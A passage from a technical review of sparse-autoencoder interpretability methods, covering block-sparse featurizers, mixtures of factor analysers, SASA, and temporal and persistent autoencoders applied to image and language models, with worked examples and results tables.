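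The best division gives each concept latents in proportion to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). If β is larger than α, the number of concepts the SAE discovers grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the most common concepts take a fixed share of the latents, however many there are, and the number discovered grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). A single curved concept can be enough to limit how many others the SAE discovers. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold and β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered 3 million concepts.

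Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real manifolds. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis. This case is more realistic, since Engels and colleagues found that the radius of their circles varied with the intensity of the concept.

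The encoder probably explains part of the difference. If a ReLU latent is on only within 22.5 degrees of its atom at radius 1, it turns on when the dot product exceeds about 0.92. The same latent is on within 62 degrees at radius 2 and never on at radius 0.5, so it can't cover the same tile at every radius. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which both have this limitation. TopK latents are on in wedges that keep the same angular width at any radius, so TopK SAEs may still tile where ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stop tiling.

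Michaud and colleagues also looked for closely spaced atoms in published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In some of these SAEs, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours never fired. This counts against very fine tiling. However, evenly spaced atoms on a circle exceed 0.97 similarity with their neighbours only when there are at least 26 of them, so an SAE could use eight or sixteen latents for every circle without this measurement detecting them.

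## Block-sparse featurizers: a concept as a small subspace

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues describe block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), in which the atoms for one concept turn on together from the start, so nobody needs to regroup latents after training. A BSF divides its dictionary into blocks of a few atoms each. Each block is on or off as a unit, and the atoms in an active block can combine in any proportions.

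### From on/off concepts to a count of blocks

Fel and colleagues start from the additive mixture of manifolds, in which an activation is a sum of points, one from the manifold of each concept present. They also assume that each manifold lies in a flat subspace of b dimensions, where b is small. A curve that bends through fifty dimensions breaks this assumption because no small subspace can contain it, even though a single number specifies any point on it.

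A code for such activations has to specify which concepts are present and where on its manifold each one lies. Only the first part should be sparse, so the prior treats the two parts differently. Independently for each concept:

- With probability 1 − π, the concept is absent and its block's part of the code is zero.
- With probability π, the concept is present. Its b coordinates can then be any point within a distance R of zero, all equally likely.

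As before, the activation is the sum Dz plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². In the negative logarithm of the prior, an inactive block contributes −log(1 − π), and an active one contributes −log π + log V, where V is the volume of a b-dimensional ball of radius R. Only the difference between these two amounts affects which code is most probable, so the MAP estimate minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ · (number of active blocks)

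λ = σ² · log(V(1 − π)/π)

Suppose that on average 2 of 100 blocks are active, so π is 0.02, and that R is 2. A three-dimensional block then has a V of 33.5, and turning it on adds a penalty of 7.4σ². A single atom has a V of 4 and adds 5.3σ², so three separate atoms add 15.8σ². An ordinary SAE's penalty can therefore be lower with shattering, and a block removes most of that advantage.

The exact value of λ means little, because the formula compares a probability with a probability density, so the result depends on the units of the activations. Two of the three designs below don't use λ and instead fix the number of active blocks. The count of active blocks is more robust, since replacing the uniform distribution with a Gaussian keeps the count and adds a penalty on the squared size of active blocks.

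The prior also doesn't favor curves over other shapes, because the hypothesis is only that each concept has its own small subspace. For example, a circle and a filled disc both lie in a plane, so a two-atom block represents them equally well.

### Why only a block's norm matters

Many sets of atoms span the same subspace. As in the earlier example of two atoms rotated by 45 degrees, an L1 penalty would be lower for one pair of axes than for another, although both describe the same plane. The coordinate vector has the same length, or norm, for both pairs. A penalty that doesn't depend on the choice of axes can depend on a block's coordinates only through their norm.

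The encoder selects blocks by norm for the same reason. For example, blocks with coordinates (0.9, 0) and (0.6, 0.7) have norms of 0.9 and 0.92. If only one can be active, the encoder selects the second block, even though the first has the largest single entry. BSFs also use signed codes.

An active block's norm measures how strongly the concept is present, and its position in the subspace shows which value the concept has. Because the block's axes are arbitrary, Fel and colleagues instead use the directions in which its contributions vary most. In one block trained on the image model DINOv3, moving through the subspace leads from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets.

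### Three encoders for one decoder

The three encoders that Fel and colleagues pair with their linear decoder work as follows:

- The Vanilla BSF has an ordinary linear encoder and keeps the k blocks with the largest norms.
- The Grassmannian BSF selects blocks in the same way, but the atoms within a block must be perpendicular and of length one. The encoder reuses the decoder's weights, multiplied by one learned number.
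- The Group Lasso BSF shortens each block's coordinates by a learned threshold and sets them to zero if their norm is below it. With a threshold of 2, the coordinates (3, 4), whose norm is 5, become (1.8, 2.4), whose norm is 3. Its loss also includes a penalty on the sum of the norms.

With one atom per block, the Vanilla BSF is an AbsTopK SAE. Fel and colleagues use this version as their SAE baseline and call it TopK.

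### A test on known manifolds

To test whether blocks recover concepts, Fel and colleagues generated artificial activations from 128 concepts in 128 dimensions. Half of the concepts were straight lines, and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of points from four concepts, without noise. The concepts' dimensions add up to about 237, more than the 128 available, so their subspaces had to overlap.

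The researchers matched each concept to the block whose activity best predicted the concept's presence, then measured how well that block alone rebuilt the concept's contribution. The three BSFs had an average per-block R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.99 for a calculation given the true subspaces and which of them were active. TopK reached about 0.53, even though it could use as many atoms as the concept had dimensions.

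The data matched the BSFs' assumption exactly, and Fel and colleagues report each design at the best of many settings. The test shows that the BSF designs work when concepts are arranged this way, while the ordinary SAE failed on the same data.

Fel and colleagues also tested SMixAE, which Francel proposed for language models in 2026. It passes activations through a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, and divides the result among "experts". Each expert compresses its part to a few numbers, and the decoder uses the experts with the largest norms in the batch. SMixAE scored 0.71, which rose to 0.85 when they removed the leaky ReLU and selected experts separately for each input. They report only the combined effect of these changes, so either could account for most of the gain.

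### One region per activation, or a sum of several

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) also gives each unit several dimensions, but its decoder makes a different claim about how concepts combine. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use this older statistical method to decompose the activations of language models. It assumes the following recipe:

1. Choose one region c of activation space.
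2. Start at its centre, μ_c.
3. Add some variation along the few directions that belong to that region, then add noise.

For a given activation, MFA calculates the probability that each region produced it, and these probabilities sum to one. It then reconstructs the activation as the average of the regions' reconstructions, weighted by the probabilities.

Suppose one region lies along the horizontal axis and another along the vertical axis, both centred on zero, and the activation (2, 2) contains one concept from each. Ignoring noise, the first region reconstructs the activation as (2, 0) and the second as (0, 2). MFA weights each reconstruction by the probability that its region alone produced the activation. The two regions are equally probable, so MFA returns the average, (1, 1). A BSF's code can represent both concepts as present together, so the BSF adds the reconstructions and returns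 (2, 2).

MFA could give every combination of concepts its own region, but there are more than ten million ways to choose four concepts from 128. In the artificial test, its per-block R² was 0.38. Fel and colleagues then kept the subspaces it had learned, selected the few that best fitted each activation, and solved for their best-fitting sum. With optional further training, this raised the score to 0.88. So MFA's subspaces were largely usable, and much of the failure came from averaging them. The modified version no longer follows MFA's method, so they present it only as a heuristic.

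MFA looks better on real language models. Shafran and colleagues trained versions with 1,000 to 32,000 regions on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National" in different contexts. Others covered a whole theme, such as films, with directions that separated the genres. In most settings, moving activations towards a region's centre steered the models better than SAE latents did. *Through the LENS* (2026) extends the method to models that process both images and text.

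These results don't show that each activation belongs to one region, because a region's centre can steer well even if concepts combine by addition. The centre is an average over similar activations, like the averages used in difference-in-means. Shafran and colleagues also suggest that one concept may spread over several neighbouring regions. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that region-based featurizers explained much less variance than SAEs, which favours the additive claim.

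### Comparing block sizes by description length

Larger blocks reconstruct activations better, so reconstruction error alone can't determine the right size. Fel and colleagues instead count the bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy. The total has four parts:

- the bits that name the active blocks
- the bits for their coordinates
- the bits for the remaining error
- a share of the bits for the dictionary, which needs sending only once

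Specifying which k of G blocks are active takes log₂ C(G, k) bits. With 100 blocks of three atoms and two blocks active, there are 4,950 possible pairs, so specifying the active pair takes 12.3 bits. An SAE with the same 300 atoms could activate any six of them, and specifying which six takes 39.8 bits.

The saving depends on whether the atoms in a block tend to be active together. If an activation needs six atoms from six different blocks, identifying the blocks takes about 30 bits, and the code must include 18 coordinates instead of six.

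To choose the accuracy, the researchers rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and checked how well fixed classifiers worked. Image classification and segmentation barely worsened until R² fell below about 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9. They then trained 96 configurations of each variant on DINOv3, with blocks of 1 to 32 atoms.

At an R² of 0.8, the Grassmannian BSF needed the fewest bits with blocks of two to four atoms, and it always needed more with single atoms. The best block size for the Vanilla BSF was one to three atoms, so single directions were sometimes best. The Group Lasso BSF tolerated the largest blocks. The best size shrank as the number of blocks grew. Because the total number of bits changed little near its minimum, Fel and colleagues trust the general advantage of blocks but not any particular size.

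These comparisons held the number of blocks constant, so a dictionary with three atoms per block had three times as many atoms and active coordinates as the SAE it was compared with. The bit count includes the extra bits these require, but an SAE with the same number of atoms and active latents would have been a closer comparison.

### How many dimensions a concept uses

Fel and colleagues also measured how much of its subspace each block uses. Their main measure, the stable rank, is 1 if a block's contributions vary along one line, and b if they vary equally in all b directions. On DINOv3 it averaged between two and four, even for blocks of 16 atoms. The researchers conclude that DINOv3's concepts have about three dimensions on average.

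The same study also measured effective rank, which gives more weight to weaker directions. For blocks of 16 atoms, it was about 60 to 66 percent of the block size, or roughly ten dimensions, in the Vanilla and Grassmannian variants, but about 17 percent, or fewer than three dimensions, in Group Lasso. The figure of two to four therefore describes the strongest directions, and larger Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks did use many of the additional dimensions.

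The best-studied single block comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier researchers had found neurons in it that each detect curves at a certain orientation, and SAE atoms that detect curves at most of the orientations in between. A single Grassmannian block with 16 atoms was active at every orientation. Rotating an artificial curve through 360 degrees made the block's contribution trace a closed loop.

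They split this loop into components that repeat once, twice or three times per full turn, which held 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance. The component that repeats twice doesn't change when the curve turns by 180 degrees, which may explain why some of the known curve neurons respond similarly to opposite orientations.

Any closed loop can be split into such components, so Fel and colleagues also passed a plain circle with added noise through the same block. For that circle, each higher component held only about 0.04 percent of the variance. The higher components therefore come from the network rather than from noise or the featurizer.

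Each component needs a plane, so the three would normally take up six dimensions, more than a block of three atoms can span. Fel and colleagues call the separate SAE atoms an artifact of the featurizer, but the loop is consistent with real curve neurons, because neurons that each respond to a narrow range of orientations would together trace a loop with the same kinds of components.

Blocks can also respond to properties that many objects share. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models under a moving sun and found a DINOv3 block whose norm followed the amount of sunlight on each model. Since the norm is one number, this match alone doesn't show that the concept needs several dimensions.

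### Concepts that still split across blocks

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) independently repeated the artificial test using the Grassmannian variant with 256 blocks of three atoms. The table shows the mean R² for concepts that occurred independently and for concepts that tended to occur together.

| Method | Independent concepts | Correlated concepts |
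|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents regrouped (first method) | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, latents regrouped (second method) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping an SAE's latents after training closes much of the gap when concepts are independent. It works less well when concepts are correlated, because it groups latents by which ones are active together and so can merge concepts that often co-occur. The BSF's 0.77 is well below the range that Fel and colleagues reported, possibly because Jerpelea and Ananthram used a standard configuration instead of the best of many.

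The BSFs often split a concept between two blocks, each covering directions that the other lacked. For example, one block could cover the plane of a helix's circle and the other the line along its axis. Tiling would instead divide the helix into separate stretches.

Changing the number of blocks did not prevent the splits, even with 128 blocks for 128 concepts. Allowing more active blocks made the splits worse. With eight active, no concept stayed in one block. Yet over ten training runs, every concept ended up in a single block at least once, so no concept was inherently too difficult to keep in one block.

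Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 of these pairs through training. Around the third pass through the data, both blocks in a pair began to respond to the same concept. Their subspaces became more alike, then moved apart until they were nearly perpendicular. By that point each block covered variation that the other missed, so removing either would have increased the error. The researchers can't fully explain the pattern. With four active blocks for four concepts, using two on one concept should leave another without a block.

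They also trained BSFs on DINOv3 and CLIP and again found most features split among several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see a feature's effect on the model.

### Tournament Top-K

To reduce splitting, Jerpelea and Ananthram changed how the encoder selects blocks. Tournament Top-K works as follows:

1. Go through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest.
2. Accept a block unless its subspace overlaps by more than 0.1 with that of a block already accepted. If it does, skip it and record a win for the accepted block.
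3. Stop after accepting k blocks.
4. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, always prefer the one with more wins from then on.

Suppose k is 2, blocks A, B and C have norms of 5, 4 and 3, and only A and B overlap. Ordinary selection keeps A and B, while the tournament keeps A and C. If A and B split one concept between them, they can no longer reconstruct it together. Each must learn the whole concept for the inputs where it is selected, so they become more alike until their overlap passes 0.5 and only one remains in use.

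The rule needs two thresholds because many blocks overlap early in training and later settle on different concepts. At an overlap of 0.1, only about a third of the pairs are true splits. For the same reason, the tournament starts only after about 16 passes through the data. With correlated concepts, the tournament raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90.

The rule assumes that different concepts occupy nearly separate subspaces. This mostly holds in the artificial data, where each subspace has a random orientation. If a network gives "dog" and "cat" overlapping subspaces, as conditional orthogonality allows, the tournament could discard one of the two correct blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram report results for the tournament only on artificial data.

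### SASA

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) propose SASA, a similar design for language models, in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. SASA selects blocks by norm, like the Vanilla BSF, and adds a penalty to discourage blocks from using more dimensions than they need. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove when an ordinary SAE must split a concept.

Suppose a concept's activations include at least a patch of a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, and the SAE can use at most k atoms for it, where k is less than d. To keep the error below ε everywhere, the number of atoms must grow at least as fast as

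(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

For a circle with one active atom, halving the error therefore takes about twice as many atoms, as in the previous section's table. In three dimensions, halving the error takes at least about four times as many atoms if one can be active and about 1.4 times as many if two can. If three can be active, three atoms are enough for a perfect reconstruction.

Allowing enough active atoms therefore removes the need to split, but an L1 penalty can still encourage splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if the penalty weight is small enough, adding another atom within the concept's subspace lowers the loss, even when the existing atoms already span that subspace. This generalises the earlier example of a circle, where more atoms meant a smaller sum of latents. The proof assumes the best possible codes and doesn't apply to TopK.

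For SASA, the best solution provably gives the concept a single block with exactly the right subspace. If two blocks each handled some of the inputs, both would have to cover all d directions, and the SAE would incur the penalty twice. The theorem covers a single concept spread evenly over a sphere, with one block active at a time. The blocks in Jerpelea and Ananthram's experiments split when several concepts were present, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach the best solution.

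For each block, SASA multiplies the decoder by the encoder and penalizes the sum of the product's singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the block passes on one direction of the activation, so the penalty weakens directions that contribute little. Dalili and Mahdavi tested it on artificial concepts of one to eight dimensions, using blocks of ten atoms. They counted the directions needed to reach 90 percent of the sum of the squared singular values. The penalty reduced this number from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional concepts, but only from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional ones. It therefore helps distinguish low-dimensional concepts from high-dimensional ones, although a block still uses about four directions for a one-dimensional concept.

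The researchers compared SASA with ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 Small, giving each model the same number of atoms and 120 active coordinates per token. SASA's atoms were grouped into 4,096 blocks of six. For ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and countries, SASA's absorption rate was 24 percent, compared with 46 percent for a Matryoshka SAE, the best of the others. This comparison favours blocks because the researchers scored each block of six atoms as one unit but scored each SAE atom separately.

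A fairer test gave each method up to six coordinates and used a classifier to identify the member of the family, such as which weekday a text mentions. Accuracy was 86 percent for SASA and 69 percent for BatchTopK. With up to 24 coordinates, it was 95 and 87 percent. SASA preserved the model's predictions slightly less well than the SAEs did. Short written descriptions predicted the activity of SASA's blocks less accurately than the activity of SAE latents, perhaps because one block covers several related values.

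These results give some support for using blocks in language models, although Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be a poor fit if applied directly to language or video.

### Guiding blocks with labelled objects

Labels can also help keep a concept in one block. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, train a Vanilla BSF on DINOv3 using outlines of objects in photographs. For each of 75 categories, they initialise one block with the main directions of the patches inside the outlines. After some ordinary training, they select a block for each category and add two losses. One encourages the selected block to reconstruct the difference between the object's patches and their surroundings, and the other encourages blocks to be more active on the object than elsewhere.

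With 4,096 blocks, the selected block rebuilt 43 percent of this difference, compared with 21 percent in a Vanilla BSF. This gain is unsurprising, because the training rewards almost the same quantity. Nearly all of the gain came from the new losses, while the initial directions mainly helped blocks to locate objects. The variance explained across all activations fell from 80 to 77 percent.

Chang and Krutsylo also asked language models whether pairs of image regions that strongly activated a block shared a specific meaning. With 75 blocks per featurizer, the answer was yes for 93 percent of pairs from the guided version and 60 percent from a Vanilla BSF. A Vanilla BSF with the same object losses, but without the special starting directions or automatic loss weighting, reached 68 percent.

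Guidance also helped somewhat with categories whose outlines the researchers withheld. One block detected 66 percent of the images containing such a category, compared with 57 percent without guidance, with false alarms on about 5 percent of the other images. On artificial manifolds, every guided block assigned to a concept recovered it with an R² above 0.90 in every run. Blocks can therefore hold concepts that training without guidance often splits.

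Even with guidance, one block rebuilt less than half of the difference between an object and its surroundings. The network may not represent an object category as one concept. For example, it may represent a bird's feathers, shape and typical background separately.

### Is the block size found or imposed?

So far, researchers have mostly set the size of each subspace in advance. Jerpelea and Ananthram used three atoms per block, Dalili and Mahdavi used six or eight, and Chang and Krutsylo used twelve in their main model. The MFAs on language models had ten directions per region, partly to keep training manageable.

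The measurements on GPT-2 don't show a best block size. Dalili and Mahdavi varied the number of atoms per block while keeping the number of atoms fixed at 12,288 and the number of active coordinates at 120. In the table, a score of 100 percent for preserved predictions means the reconstruction doesn't harm the model's predictions. The classifier that identified family members could use up to 24 coordinates.

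| Atoms per block | Preserved predictions | Family absorption | Family member identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0% | 51.4% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 36.0% | 95.7% |
| 6 | 98.5% | 25.5% | 95.7% |
| 8 | 98.4% | 5.1% | 91.4% |

The best block size differs for each measure and also depends on sparsity. With 240 active coordinates, absorption was lower for blocks of six atoms than for blocks of eight.

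Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to let training assign concepts to blocks of one, two or three atoms. Three-atom blocks cover more directions, so their norms tend to be larger whatever the concept (about 1.7 times those of single atoms on random activations), and the encoder selected them too often. When they divided each norm by its expected size, the encoder selected too many single atoms instead. A penalty on block size and a version based on JumpReLU also failed. They found that a correct assignment would have had a lower loss than blocks of equal size, but training did not reach it because moving a concept out of the block where it had settled would have raised the loss for a long time.

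*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an autoencoder that accurately estimates the dimensions of manifolds from data. Its theory covers data in which each point lies on one of several manifolds. If an activation is instead the sum of a point on a circle and a point on a helix, each representing a different concept, such a method could at best find the dimension of the combination, not of each concept.

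The number of dimensions a block uses also does not reveal how many dimensions its concept has. With equal blocks of three atoms, Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three unrelated one-dimensional concepts in one block. Such a block can have a stable rank of three, so some of DINOv3's "three-dimensional concepts" could be mixtures of this kind. If the merged concepts rarely occur together, the block's contributions should lie mostly along three separate lines. A single concept shaped like a sphere can have the same stable rank, but its contributions would also fill the directions between those lines.

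## Temporal and spatial autoencoders: concepts that persist across tokens and image patches

Blocks change how an SAE divides up one activation, but the SAE still encodes each activation independently of its neighbours. Yet a recipe stays about cooking for hundreds of tokens, and a dog in a photograph covers many adjacent patches. Several recent designs try to take neighbouring tokens or patches into account.

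### A penalty summed over tokens

For a text of T tokens, the sparse coding loss is a sum with one term per token:

Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λS(zₜ) )

Lubana and colleagues apply the MAP reading to this sum. Because the penalty appears in the exponent of the prior, adding up penalties over tokens means multiplying priors:

P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

Under this prior, the codes at different tokens are independent and follow the same distribution, so the expected number of concepts is the same at the first token as at the thousandth.

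Suppose a latent for cooking is on at 1 percent of tokens. A prior that treats tokens as independent gives a probability of 0.0001 that it is on at two neighbouring tokens. If the topic carries over to the next token 90 percent of the time, the true probability is 0.009, which is 90 times as high. The loss has no term for this difference, so a latent that is on at ten neighbouring tokens adds the same penalty as one that is on at ten scattered tokens.

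Mencattini and colleagues make the same point for images with a shuffling argument. If the activations of a photograph with sky above and grass below are put in a random order, a trained SAE still gives each activation the same code, so the loss stays the same. The shuffling has to come after the network has processed the photograph, because scrambling the photograph itself would change the activations.

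An independent prior doesn't force the codes to be independent. If every activation in a recipe contains the cooking direction, an ordinary SAE can turn on its cooking latent at every token, because this lowers the reconstruction error. The prior matters mainly when two codes reconstruct an activation about equally well. A loss that included neighbouring activations could then favour the code that fits them better. Only TopK strictly fixes the number of concepts, since the other encoders can turn on more latents late in a text.

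### How much of an activation comes from its context

Lubana and colleagues looked for dependence between tokens in the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position in a text. For each position, they took activations from many texts, scaled them to length one, and averaged the squared dot product over all pairs. Their estimate is one divided by this average. It equals d if the activations spread evenly over d perpendicular directions.

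The estimate rose steadily over the course of the text but stayed nearly flat when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text. They conclude that later activations need more concepts to explain them, which conflicts with the assumption that the expected number of concepts is constant.

However, the measure compares different texts, so it can rise even if no single activation contains more concepts. Suppose every activation contains one concept, chosen from 10 possibilities at the first token and 100 at the hundredth. The estimate then rises from 10 to 100, although the correct L0 is 1 at every token. Texts probably accumulate concepts, but they also become less similar to each other, and this measure can't separate the two effects.

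The second experiment measured how much of an activation lies in the space spanned by the activations before it. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80 percent of the variance, while 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would explain about 22 percent on average, so activations share a lot with their context.

The 80 percent figure is an upper limit on how predictable an activation is, because the best combination of the 500 earlier activations is fitted to the activation itself. A real prediction would have to be made without using that activation. Activations from unrelated texts would probably also match it better than random directions do, because a model's activations tend to vary along some of the same directions whatever the text.

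### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues built a featurizer that assumes independence only for the part of an activation that its context doesn't explain. They call it Temporal Feature Analysis. (The conference version of their paper calls it a Temporal SAE, a name that another team uses for the different method described below.) It processes each token as follows:

1. Encode the current activation and all earlier ones with a ReLU layer.
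2. Use attention to compare the current token with the earlier ones and give each earlier token a weight.
3. Take the weighted average of the earlier tokens' encodings. This is the predictable code.
4. Decode the predictable code and subtract the result from the current activation.
5. Encode what remains with an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder. This is the novel code.
6. Add the two codes and decode the sum.

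Training minimises the reconstruction error, and the limit on active latents applies only to the novel code.

In a simplified example, the atoms are two perpendicular directions, one for a text's topic and one for the current word. Three successive tokens have activations (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 3). A TopK SAE with k = 1 gives the codes (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3), so the topic latent turns off at the third token even though the topic is as strong as before. If Temporal Feature Analysis weights the first two tokens equally, its predictable code for the third is (2, 0.5). The remainder is (0, 2.5), which a single novel latent can represent exactly.

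Lubana and colleagues prove that ordinary SAEs have a general version of this problem. If activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents, an accurate SAE must use different latents for some activations that are close together.

The word "predictable" is slightly misleading, because the current activation helps determine the weights in step 2. The method finds what an activation has in common with its past, which is easier than forecasting it. Lubana and colleagues also point out that the novel codes needn't be independent over time either, so their method still makes an assumption that may be false.

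After training on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 79 percent of the variance on web text, the same as BatchTopK. The predictable part made up about 80 percent of the reconstruction by length but explained only 17 percent of the variance by itself, while the novel part explained 66 percent. Much of the predictable part may therefore be content that hardly changes from one token to the next.

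The predictable code can have thousands of nonzero entries, so it isn't sparse in the usual sense. Within a text, however, predictable codes vary along only about 20 to 30 directions, compared with roughly 400 for novel codes.

### Stories, garden paths and dialogues

To compare the codes on stories, Lubana and colleagues split the activations into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part with about equal energy. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the similarities between tokens in each code match those in each part.

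| Code | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Ordinary SAEs lean towards the fast part but do contain some of the slow part. Temporal Feature Analysis separates the two much more cleanly.

For another test, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear breaks between events. In one, two girls look at the stars until one opens her laptop, and the story turns into Python code. The researchers report that the predictable codes of two tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 when the tokens came from the same event and −0.04 when they came from different events. For a TopK SAE, the figures were 0.13 and 0.02.

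High similarity within an event comes partly from averaging, because neighbouring tokens have nearly the same past. The low similarity between events is more informative, because a plain running average would change only gradually after a break. The attention must therefore be selecting tokens from the current event. But some breaks were as sharp as the switch from a story to code, so ordinary text would be a harder test.

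Garden-path sentences lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is a verb. When Lubana and colleagues grouped the words of such sentences by their predictable codes, the groups fitted the correct reading, whereas groups based on ordinary SAE codes fitted the misleading one. The researchers then measured how similar the average codes for the subject, verb and object were to one another in 50 garden-path sentences and in 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities barely differed between versions for the predictable code but changed considerably for the other codes.

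The researchers reason that a model processing text from left to right has to keep both interpretations open until it reaches the object, and that the predictable code reflects this. But a code that barely depended on the exact words would give the same result. The groupings of individual sentences are better evidence, although they are only examples and don't measure how often the method finds the correct interpretation.

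For dialogue, the researchers took the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations and used UMAP to draw each code as a path in two dimensions. They then measured how much the paths wind, with lower scores for straighter paths. In the conversation they show, the predictable code scored about 2, while the novel code and the ordinary SAEs scored 25 to 30. Only the predictable code cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the scores don't directly measure winding in the full code.

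One experiment tested whether the predictable part affects what the model does. The researchers placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave the model a 500-step random walk between neighbouring words. The model learned to predict neighbours on the grid, and the predictable codes reproduced the grid's layout. Replacing the predictable code at the last token with the code for another word changed the model's predictions as expected for only four of the nine words, but the same edit with ordinary SAE codes worked for none. This shows that the model uses some of what the predictable code contains.

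The method worked best in the middle layers. At layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B, about four-fifths of the way through, the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that the assumption behind ordinary SAEs may be right for such late layers, where the model's activations have to serve mainly to predict the next token.

### Temporal SAEs

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) keep the ordinary encoder and decoder and change only the loss. They assume that each activation combines high-level variables, such as the topic, which stay nearly constant through a text, and low-level variables, such as a word's part of speech, which change from token to token.

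They reserve the first 20 percent of the latents for the high-level variables. As in a Matryoshka SAE, these latents must also reconstruct the activation by themselves. A second loss, the contrastive loss, applies only to the first group. Training uses pairs of neighbouring tokens from many texts. With z for the high-level code and s for cosine similarity, the loss for one pair is

−log [ exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁)) / Σ exp(s(zₜ, z′)) ]

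The sum runs over the preceding-token codes z′ of every text in the batch, including the pair's own. A second, symmetric term starts from the preceding token instead.

Suppose the batch has four texts. If a token's code has a similarity of 0.9 with the previous token's code in the same text and 0.1 with those from the other three texts, the loss is 0.85. If all four similarities are 0.9, the loss is 1.39. Making every code identical therefore doesn't minimize the loss, and the high-level latents have to stay stable within a text while differing between texts.

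Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 20. On Gemma, the SAEs explained 75 percent of the variance, the same as a Matryoshka SAE and one percentage point less than a BatchTopK SAE. Classifiers trained on their codes identified the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, better than classifiers trained on the other SAEs' codes, and identified parts of speech about as well.

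The high-level latents were also better for steering. Across 30 latents, they added the intended concept to the output with less loss of coherence. Strong steering with the other SAEs often made the model repeat a word. The researchers note that steering usually turns a latent up over a whole passage, which suits latents that normally stay active that long.

Changes to the contrastive loss affected which concepts the SAE found. When the researchers compared each token with a random earlier token from the same text instead of the one just before it, accuracy at identifying which question a token came from rose by 0.11, and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10. When they replaced the contrast between texts with a simple penalty on differences between neighbouring codes, accuracy fell by 0.07 on subjects and by 0.10 on questions. Reconstruction error hardly changed in either case, so it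 can't be used to determine which version matches the network.

### Persistent SAEs

In a Temporal SAE, the researcher decides in advance how many latents should change slowly. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide separately for each latent. An ordinary BatchTopK encoder produces a sparse code aₜ, and each latent j then blends its new value with its previous state:

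hⱼ,ₜ = λⱼ · hⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λⱼ) · aⱼ,ₜ

Here λⱼ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999, unrelated to the penalty weight λ used elsewhere. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states h. If λⱼ is 0, the latent behaves like one in an ordinary SAE. If λⱼ is 0.9 and the encoder outputs 10 once and 0 afterwards, the state is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on.

No term in the loss rewards slow latents, so λⱼ grows only if keeping earlier state improves reconstruction. On Pythia-160M, the median λⱼ settled between 0.13 and 0.14 from five different starting points, so a typical latent keeps only about an eighth of its state from one token to the next. A small minority were much slower. One latent on Gemma 2 2B, which responded to cosmology, had a λⱼ of 0.918, so its state halves about every eight tokens without new input. Larger models had slower latents, with a median of 0.34 for Pythia-12B.

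In these results, most latents work best with almost no memory, as the ordinary SAE assumes, but some work better with more.

Persistent SAEs explained 93 percent of the variance on Pythia and 73 percent on Gemma, close to BatchTopK's 94 and 73 percent. However, their states have about 480 to 560 nonzero entries per token, many of them left over from earlier tokens. When Luo and colleagues kept only the 20 largest entries, Persistent SAEs explained 69 percent of the variance on Gemma, while BatchTopK explained 72 percent under the same limit.

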